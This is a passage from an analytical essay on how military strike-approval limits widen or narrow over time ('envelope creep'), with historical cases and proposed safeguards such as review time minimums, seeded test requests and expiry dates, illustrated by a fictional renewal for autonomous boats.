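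The investigation gives Townsend's side some support. If the approving officer expected no civilians in the building, no casualty threshold would have sent the request higher. The same was probably true of the school in Minab. But a more experienced approver might have asked when anyone had last watched the building. The analysis in The Cipher Brief defends the delegation as lawful and rational, but accepts that a junior commander may understand less of the wider situation than a senior one.

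Even if Scrocca's statement is true, faster approval could still increase civilian deaths. Suppose that commanders approve 100 strikes a month, each with an expected toll of 0.2 civilians, or 20 deaths in all. If faster approval lets them carry out 150 equally risky strikes, the expected toll rises to 30, even though nobody has become more tolerant of deaths in any one strike. Coalition aircraft did drop about 23 per cent more bombs after the change, with the total rising from just under 5,700 in November and December to more than 7,000 in January and February.

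Delegation may not have caused that increase, because the fighting also intensified in those months and moved into the more crowded half of the city. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar streets under the old and new arrangements, and the coalition appears not to have published such a comparison.

The self-defence exception provides better evidence of creep. It let troops in immediate danger call in a strike and skip most of the usual checks. The New York Times reported in November 2021 that a secretive American task force in Syria was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of its strikes by late 2018, according to an Air Force officer who had reviewed them, although its soldiers usually worked well behind the front line. An Army general later examined one of the task force's strikes, at Baghuz in 2019, and found no breach of the rules of engagement, so the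 figure doesn't prove that the claims were false. But if the figure is right, an exception for emergencies had become the normal way to approve an attack, without anyone needing to ask for wider limits.

### Afghanistan narrows its rules

In May 2009 American aircraft bombed the village of Granai in western Afghanistan during a battle with the Taliban. Afghan officials said about 140 civilians died. American investigators counted far fewer but acknowledged that some strikes had broken the rules. General Stanley McChrystal took command of international forces in June, and in early July he directed leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still defend themselves. McChrystal argued that the coalition could lose the war despite winning battles if it turned Afghans against it.

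In March 2010 McChrystal also barred his troops from raiding homes at night unless Afghan forces were present. He said night raids were effective but came "at a steep cost in terms of the perceptions of the Afghan people."

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 359 civilian deaths to air strikes by international forces in 2009, down 35 per cent from 552 in 2008. McChrystal's directive can't account for all of the drop, because it applied for only half of 2009 and earlier commanders had already tightened some rules. The drop does show that more fighting need not mean more civilian deaths from air strikes, since the war was intensifying and the total number of civilians killed by all sides rose.

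Two months after the directive, a German colonel near Kunduz called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. To get the aircraft, he reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although none of his troops were nearby. The bombs killed dozens of civilians who had gathered to collect fuel. As with the strikes in Syria, an officer used the exception for troops in danger to get past the ordinary limit. Narrower limits give people who want to strike more reason to use such exceptions, so a commander who tightens a rule also has to watch how often her subordinates get around it.

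Limits can also tighten without a decision from the top. Some troops complained that intermediate headquarters had added their own restrictions to McChrystal's. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but prohibited subordinate commanders from tightening the directive without his approval. If each headquarters adds a small margin of safety, the soldiers at the bottom may have much less freedom than the commander intended. This is the reverse of envelope creep, but the cause is the same. Each level adjusts the version it received, and nobody compares the result with the original.

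### Strikes outside declared war zones

American presidents have set separate rules for killing suspected terrorists in countries where the United States is not openly at war. In May 2013 Obama approved written guidance that allowed a strike only against someone who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, and had to consider capture first. Senior officials from several agencies reviewed the proposed targets.

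Obama had already been using drones for four years, so this is a rare case of a leader tightening limits on a power he had used himself. Public criticism of the strikes was one reason, and the 2012 election was another. In November 2012, the New York Times reported that the White House had hurried to write rules down in case Mitt Romney won, because officials didn't want to leave a successor with such loosely defined powers. They may have seen the dangers of a broad permission more clearly once they imagined someone else using it.

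The guidance had large exceptions. It did not cover "areas of active hostilities," a label the government applied to Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Obama had also secretly excused the CIA from the imminent-threat requirement in Pakistan, where most of its drone strikes took place. Officials could also be wrong when they were nearly certain. In January 2015, a CIA strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, who officials did not know were in the building.

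In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" for at least 180 days, which let commanders there use looser war-zone rules without White House review of each strike. U.S. Africa Command carried out 35 strikes in Somalia that year. At that pace, a single 180-day approval would cover about 17 strikes.

That October he replaced Obama's guidance altogether. Agencies now agreed on operating principles for a whole country, and commanders chose targets under those principles. The new rules, which the Biden administration disclosed in 2021, no longer required a target to threaten Americans personally. They still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but allowed variations. Officials reviewing the policy found that the principles for some countries required near certainty only for women and children, and accepted "reasonable certainty"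 for adult men. Strikes in Somalia rose to 63 in 2019.

President Biden suspended these rules on his first day in office and required White House permission for strikes outside war zones. In October 2022 he restored much of Obama's approach, including the requirements for near certainty that strikes would harm no civilians and for presidential approval before anyone was added to the target list. His rules had exceptions too, including for the defence of partner forces. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Trump had lifted the restrictions again, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth had signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to choose targets. Hegseth confirmed the report on social media. The United States declared about ten strikes in Somalia in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, although a campaign against the local branch of the Islamic State accounted for many of them.

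These changes were mostly deliberate policy. Two of the four loosened the rules and two tightened them, and three followed a change of president. Each time, someone at the top chose a different balance between speed and caution. A citizen who objects to the rules of 2017 or 2025 can blame the president who approved them. The exceptions to the rules are harder to judge, because a government can keep adding to its list of areas of active hostilities without changing its general rule.

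### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom Trump described as drug traffickers from a Venezuelan gang. Until then the Coast Guard had normally stopped such boats and arrested their crews. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and argued that the drugs killed Americans. Many legal scholars replied that smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, and that the people on the boats were civilians whom the military had no right to kill.

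This campaign resembles a mission envelope more closely than most counterterrorism strikes do. After a Pentagon briefing in October, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that officials needed only to show that a boat was connected to a designated organization before they attacked it, without identifying the people on board. The administration had approved a class of target and left commanders to decide which vessels belonged to it.

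The president openly decided to begin the campaign, so its first strike is not an example of creep. It is less clear whether its later growth was. In October the strikes spread to the eastern Pacific, and by the end of 2025 about 35 strikes had killed at least 115 people. The military may have had good intelligence about smuggling routes there, but the administration released little evidence about individual boats, so outsiders could not tell whether it had reasons for each extension or was treating earlier strikes as proof that more were justified.

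The campaign also outlasted a legal deadline. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. As the deadline approached in early November, the administration told lawmakers that the law didn't apply. It reasoned that the strikes were not "hostilities" because the people on the boats could hardly endanger American troops. An expiry date gives little protection if the people it constrains can decide whether it applies. Congress might have refused or changed the permission if the president had needed its consent to continue.

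### Israel after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied groups attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military loosened its rules at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack. Mid-ranking officers could now approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, including strikes on ordinary fighters as well as commanders. In earlier wars, the newspaper found, officers could often approve a strike only if they expected it to hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk hurting five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

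An order the next day capped the number of civilians whom strikes could endanger at 500 a day. Military leaders removed this cap two days later, leaving only the limit of 20 civilians per strike. On a few occasions, senior commanders also approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its forces had consistently followed the law. It argued that the conflict was unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, the way Hamas hid among civilians and its tunnel network. These are real reasons for different tactics, but they don't explain why 20 was the right number, and the military has not published its reasoning.

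The order was not an example of creep, because the high command raised the limit in a single step, within hours of the attack. In November 2023, amid foreign criticism and a need to conserve ammunition, the military halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. The rules, including this limit, stayed much looser than before the war, but an official who compared the new limit only with October's would have seen a large reduction.

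### Which changes were creep?

The sequences differ in who moved the limits and in whether anyone considered the total change.

| Sequence | Who or what moved the limits | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Separate decisions after attacks on ships | Closest to creep among the formal changes |
| Islamic State, 2015–16 | A new strategy, then delegation | Mostly policy |
| Self-defence strikes in Syria, by 2018 | Troops' growing use of an exception | Creep in practice, if the reported figure is right |
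| Afghanistan, 2009–10 | A new commander | Policy, and narrower |
| Strikes outside war zones, 2013–25 | Presidents | Policy in both directions |
| Boat strikes, 2025 | The president, then extension to new waters | Policy at first, unclear afterwards |
| Israel, 2023 | The high command, on one day | Policy |

The Gulf comes closest because American officials widened the limits twice, for different reasons, and there is no public sign that anyone asked how the changes would work together. Even there, Reagan announced the second change, and Iran's attacks on shipping gave him a reason for it. He could have justified each decision on its own and still missed the combined risk of sending more ships into disputes near a busy airport with orders not to wait for the first shot.

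Limits narrowed under pressure from people who would suffer some of the consequences of civilian deaths or have to answer for them. McChrystal needed the support of Afghans, Obama's staff worried about a successor, and Israel's commanders faced foreign criticism and a shortage of ammunition. There is no public record of a unit asking for a tighter limit because its own results had been bad. That fits the account of renewals in which nobody on the staff is assigned to propose narrower limits, although a routine request of this kind would probably never become public.

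The same is true of small requests to widen a limit. Journalists hear when a president rewrites a policy or a general changes who may approve a strike, but they are much less likely to hear that a permission for one block in Ramadi covered two blocks the next day and lasted six hours instead of three. Creep would be most likely in these small approvals, which officers renew often and under pressure. Only the military has the records needed to compare each day's permissions with the first day's and look for the evidence behind any difference.

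## Measures to keep approval genuine

Records of each day's permissions are useful only if the approver has to read them before signing the next permission. Armed forces could write that duty, and several others, into the approval procedure. The bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 focus instead on the moment of attack.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, except in missile defence. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This check might not have saved the school in Minab, because the old database entry that listed it as a military site could have counted as a non-AI source.

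Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, has introduced a bill covering "high-consequence decisions". Gizmodo reports that a high-ranking official would have to approve such actions. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), the people making these decisions would need documented authority and the practical ability to override or terminate the system, but nobody can override boats that have lost their link. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Pentagon's directive already uses almost the same words, and people still disagree about what they require.

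### A minimum time to decide

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a more exact rule, under which at least five seconds would have to pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule is meant for operators who have time to read a confidence score but not to question it. It would exempt systems that intercept projectiles already in flight, such as Trophy, which protects vehicles from rockets. In a longer paper, ARI adds that commanders could waive the rule for operational need if they notified Congress.

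The five-second figure comes partly from research on drivers taking over from an automated car. ARI interprets this research as showing that people can't build even minimal awareness of a scene in under three seconds and gain little after seven. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds. The participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placements stopped improving at 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20. Judging whether a vessel is closing on the task group requires estimating relative speed, so the study supports a longer window better than a five-second one.

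ARI also argues that long delays do harm, citing research in which identification suffered when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. That finding is a reason to avoid old data, but it doesn't count against taking ten seconds to think with a live picture.

ARI acknowledges that time alone is not enough, as its own example shows. In 2003 a Patriot crew with less than ten seconds to react shot down a British Tornado jet. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a second accident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, which triggered an automatic engagement. He either didn't know it would or had forgotten.

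A five-second delay would matter little when a boat has followed a contact for an hour, but more when an enemy's weapons fire without any delay. An operator can also satisfy the rule by waiting five seconds and then pressing the button. For boats that attack without a link, the fleet commander would need to use the waiver, perhaps for the whole 72 hours. She could rubber-stamp the waiver like any other pre-authorization, although the notices to Congress would at least show how often commanders used it.

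A minimum review time measured in seconds would not constrain an official who has a day to decide. For an envelope, the minimum would have to depend on the length of the request. An average reader needs about twenty minutes to read 5,000 words, so a headquarters could refuse to accept a signature on a request of that length until the commander had had the complete file for, say, four hours. This would stop the quickest approvals. However, some Utah judges may have opened a warrant application and gone to dinner, and an official could similarly leave a file open on her desk without reading it.

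### Reasons, scenarios and separate opinions

The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum requires officials to justify a refusal but apparently not an approval. A fairer rule would require a written reason for either decision, and would require an approving official to name a fact that would have made her refuse. If the fleet commander writes that she would have refused a box that crossed a ferry route, she has to check whether the proposed box does.

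The support for this rule is indirect, because it comes from a study of people answering general-knowledge questions rather than approving attacks. In 1980 the psychologists Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people judged their own accuracy better after writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong. The rule takes only a few minutes to follow, but a tired official can copy last week's reason, as officers in Niger copied old plans. An inspector who reads ten approvals in a row will notice if the same sentence appears in all of them.

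A commander can also make the requesters explain how their plan would work in specific scenarios. She might ask what the boats will do if a missile craft has a fishing boat in tow, or if a ceasefire begins after the boats lose their link. This would expose misunderstandings that a polished summary hides. She has to choose the scenarios herself, because the staff will have prepared for its own.

Hospitals use something similar when doctors change shifts. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23 per cent at nine hospitals after a new handover programme, which had incoming doctors summarize what they had heard. The programme also included training and a standard format, so it is unclear how much the summaries contributed. For the fleet commander, a session might take half an hour of several officers' time. Her staff would soon learn her favourite questions,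 and might describe what they hope the classifier will do. They would find it harder to rehearse for a test that plays recorded contacts through the software.

Deference to earlier signers and to machine-written drafts needs a different remedy. Each reviewer can record a view, including preferred limits and their main doubt, before seeing the software's proposal or anyone else's opinion. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, including comparison groups, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them commit to an answer first. People made to think first relied less on bad advice than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least.

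Independent opinions restore much of the benefit of extra signatures, provided the reviewers don't all use the same faulty summary, so at least one should look at other evidence, such as a recent photograph. Officers can undermine this independence by informally agreeing on their opinions beforehand. They may also write vaguely, because a recorded doubt could embarrass them or their commander at a later inquiry.

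### Seeded test requests

Unlike the other measures, a seeded test request shows whether the fleet commander would catch a defect. Someone outside her staff writes a deliberately defective request, places it among the real ones, and makes sure nobody can carry it out if she signs.

Airports have long used this method. Software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage, then tells the screener afterwards that the threat was false. This measures how often each screener finds the inserted images, and makes threats seem less rare. In a 2007 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again.

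Screeners who catch inserted images may still miss real smugglers. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screening agency had used inserted images for years. In one test the screeners missed the item while searching the investigator by hand, a step that inserted X-ray images don't test. Similarly, catching a planted ferry route might show that the commander reads maps carefully, but not that she would notice an outdated traffic forecast.

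Another problem is that each commander would face too few seeded defects to measure her detection rate precisely. If a commander catches three of ten, the 95 per cent range for her true rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even nine out of ten would leave a range from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. At 120 requests a year with one in ten seeded, ten tests would take ten months. A navy could pool the results of twenty commanders with five tests each. If they caught 30 defects out of 100, the range would narrow to between about 21 and 40 per cent. This would give a useful estimate for the approval system as a whole, but very little information about any one commander.

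Testing with false requests takes up review time and can damage trust between a commander and her staff. A leaked list of tests would make the results worthless, and experienced officers may recognize a false request because they know where the ships are. The most serious risk is that a unit carries out a false request. To prevent this, the test team should withhold the code that the boats need to load an envelope.

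### Expiry and the price of widening

Envelope creep needs other measures. The simplest is an expiry date, which creates an occasion to object but depends on someone being ready to do so. The record of such dates in American law is mixed. A presidential declaration of national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, yet presidents were still continuing the Iran emergency of 1979 more than 45 years later. By contrast, when a surveillance power that the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk lapsed in June 2015, Congress restored it within days in a form that ended the bulk collection. Opponents had had two years to prepare since Edward Snowden's leaks.

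The deadline could also stop a good mission because an official was asleep. To reduce that risk, a headquarters could allow one extension of a few hours, under the existing limits or narrower ones. Without that cap, officials could extend the mission repeatedly or decide that the deadline doesn't apply to them, as the Trump administration did with the boat strikes.

A stricter form of renewal requires the staff to justify every limit as though no earlier envelope existed, so that the old envelope is no longer the starting point. Jimmy Carter applied the same idea to budgets, introducing zero-based budgeting in Georgia as governor and in the federal government as president. The Reagan administration dropped the federal version in 1981. Thomas Lauth, a political scientist who studied the Georgia system, found that officials still worked largely from the previous year's figures. A staff that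 had to write a new case every three days would probably do the same. It might do the work properly if it had to write a full case only at every fourth renewal and otherwise had to justify only the limits it wanted to change.

Comparing each envelope with the original takes much less work, since it only adds one column to the form. It would have exposed the steady 10 per cent increases that a reviewer with a 15 per cent threshold missed. A staff can avoid this check by declaring a new mission, whose first envelope then counts as the original. The rule should therefore treat any envelope for the same force in the same waters as a continuation.

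The fleet commander might also be allowed to renew or narrow an envelope herself but required to submit any widening to her superior on a separate page. Caution would then be the quicker choice. American practice has recently moved the other way. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports, from interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, that the Trump administration lowered the level at which officials can authorize lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

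Approval by a superior takes longer, and the superior may know less about the waters than the commander does. Staffs would also have a reason to request a very wide envelope at the start to avoid widening it later. Others might call a change a clarification, or alter the classifier's settings without changing the wording. To cover both cases, the form can define widening as any change, in wording or settings, that raises the expected number of attacks on civilians.

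### Review needs staff and data

These comparisons all depend on knowing what the force did inside its last envelope. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to improve how it prevents, records and investigates civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives. In February 2025 it had mostly completed seven and partly completed four, according to the report's main text (an appendix lists six and five). The acting policy chief and the Army secretary then proposed deep cuts. Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped work on the plan.

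The losses affect several of the measures described above:

- The Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to enter use on 1 October 2025.
- The Army also halted funding for instructors who trained red teams, the independent groups that look for mistaken identifications and other flaws in a plan. Such people would be well suited to writing seeded test requests.
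- The steering committee in charge of the plan had not met since December 2024.
- Many commands moved their civilian-harm specialists to other jobs.

The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme shrank from just under 200 staff to about two dozen, according to a ProPublica count cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Pete Hegseth Cut the CHMR Program in 2025?* (2026). Central Command said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists but kept one. (Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said it had ten before the cuts.) Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the Pentagon may now restore part of the programme.

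The Pentagon disputes some of this. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, told the inspector general that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still had full-time staff, and he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested to a House committee that some of the disruption came from reorganization, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The inspector general lists both recommendations in the report as unresolved.

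The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* relays reporting that the centre fell from 40 people to nine, and that those who remain say they are not allowed to investigate incidents like the Minab strike. It also quotes a defence official who called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, although Maven had put the school forward as a target. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the department pushed him out, told The Intercept (2026) that the centre has had little or no visibility into operations. He has reason to be bitter, but the inspector general's findings are consistent with his account.

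Just Security questions the inspector general's independence because the administration dismissed the previous one and had earlier ties to the successor. This is little reason to discount the findings, since an office that favoured the administration would be more likely to soften its criticism than to invent it.

Money alone would not have fixed the data. In the week of the report, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned database could have helped, although user testing had found it still unusable when the Army suspended the work. The steering committee tracked progress with a tool in which units entered their own data, which a policy official called incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff says that it checked the entries, but the inspector general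 could not confirm this because officials refused access to the tool. Approvers have the same difficulty verifying reports at renewal when a unit is the only source of information on its own attacks.

The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but that count excludes deaths from the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

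In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, chooses its targets. In late June the command paused the strikes, partly to evaluate its procedures and partly to help Venezuela after an earthquake. It resumed them in August with revised guidance on identifying vessels, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*, which cites a report to Congress. So a command can stop a campaign and change its rules. But this review came after dozens of strikes. The command would not reveal what it had found or changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits became narrower.

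Findings also have to reach officials before they approve the next mission. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported, citing sources, that the Minab report had been all but complete for months and that the Pentagon meant to hold it until after the elections. A House bill would require the department to submit the report to a committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon can avoid that deadline by not declaring the investigation complete, and it was still describing the investigation as ongoing. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

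### One renewal of the boats' envelope

The fictional boats have finished their original 72 hours and one renewal, which stretched the box from 60 miles to 66. The staff now asks for a second renewal. Before anyone opens the draft, the fleet commander writes down the limits she expects to approve, which are 72 hours and the existing one-mile rule. Her lawyer and intelligence officer record their views separately.

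The form compares the request with the original as well as with the envelope in force.

| Limit | Original | In force | Requested | Request against original | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (square nautical miles) | 2,400 | 2,640 | 2,880 | 20% larger | 2,160, then 240 more from her superior |
| Period | 72 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 33% longer | 48 hours |
| Target class | One type of missile craft | Same | Same | No change | Same |
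| Force | One type of missile, four engagements | Same | Same | No change | Same |
| No attack if another vessel is within | 1 mile | 1 mile | Half a mile | Half the distance | 1 mile |
| Classifier score, read from the boats | 95 | 95 | 95 | No change | 95 |
| Civilian vessels expected | 100 | 110 | 320 | 3.2 times | 67 |
| False matches expected, at 1 in 200 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 3.2 times | 0.33 |
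| False matches expected, at 1 in 70 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 times | 0.95 |

The staff's draft predicted 160 civilian vessels. The commander then asked what the boats would do if the fishing season opened while they were at sea. The intelligence officer looked up the date and found that the season would open 48 hours into the new period, when traffic would triple. The forecast for the full 96 hours doubled to 320.

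The form also includes the record of the last two periods. Experts reviewed recordings of all 210 civilian vessels the boats met and found three false matches, or one in 70. At the assumed rate of one in 200, they would find three or more about 9 per cent of the time, so the classifier may be no worse than the staff thought. But nothing in the record supports looser limits. The one-mile rule prevented an attack in all three cases. In two of them, the nearest other vessel was more than half a mile away, so the shorter distance the staff wants would have let the boats fire on civilians.

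The commander keeps the one-mile rule and approves 48 hours, because the traffic forecast holds only until the season opens. Surveillance from the day before shows missile craft beyond the eastern edge of the box, and none in its western 12 miles for six days. She removes the western part and renews the remaining 54 miles at once. Nobody has approved the six-mile strip to the east, so she asks her superior to approve it and attaches the surveillance report. The boats keep working in the rest of the box until he approves the strip six hours later.

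In her written reason, she cites the surveillance and the traffic forecast. She adds that she would have refused any renewal if the last sighting of a missile craft had been more than two days old, or if the experts had found ten false matches. The experts spent nearly four hours watching the recordings from the latest period, at two minutes each. The commander spent an hour on the file and half an hour on the scenarios.

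### Delay, paperwork and volume

Delay can kill people, as it did when the crew of the USS Stark waited. The measures described here mostly slow the approval of missions, not the response to an incoming missile, which standing rules on self-defence already cover. But slower approval can still mean missing a missile craft, and a single one can sink a ship. If two enter the box in 72 hours and the boats recognize nine out of ten, keeping the boats in port for six hours means 0.15 fewer correct matches on average. Officials can avoid most of that loss by letting the existing mission continue while they consider a wider one.

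The source of the time pressure also matters. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. An air-defence crew has to work at the pace of the attacking enemy, but in Iran the White House's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to prepare targets, and a slower opening was possible.

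Officials may also learn to complete the form without doing the review it is meant to prompt. Surgical teams have had this problem with a safety checklist from the World Health Organization. In a 2009 trial at eight hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after staff began to use it. When Ontario made surgical checklists a general requirement, hospitals reported using them in nearly every operation, but researchers found no significant fall in deaths. One likely reason is that some teams ticked the boxes without having the discussions the checklist called for. The fleet commander could be filling in her form by rote within a month. Changing the scenarios each time makes that harder, and a seeded test directly measures whether she catches the planted defect.

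Narrow envelopes also bring back the many requests that pre-authorization was meant to prevent. Suppose a commander oversees 20 envelopes, each lasting 72 hours, and spends an hour on each renewal. Renewals take her about 6.7 hours a day. If she halves the area and duration of each envelope, the same coverage requires four times as many approvals, which would take nearly 27 hours a day.

She can reduce the load by fully reviewing every request for wider limits and a random quarter of the others, and spending fifteen minutes on each of the rest. If nobody asks for wider limits, the original 20 envelopes take just under three hours a day. She is most likely to approve out of habit in the short reviews, so most of the seeded tests belong there. If the tests show that she misses defects in fifteen minutes that she would catch in an hour, her headquarters has to find more reviewers or run fewer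 missions.
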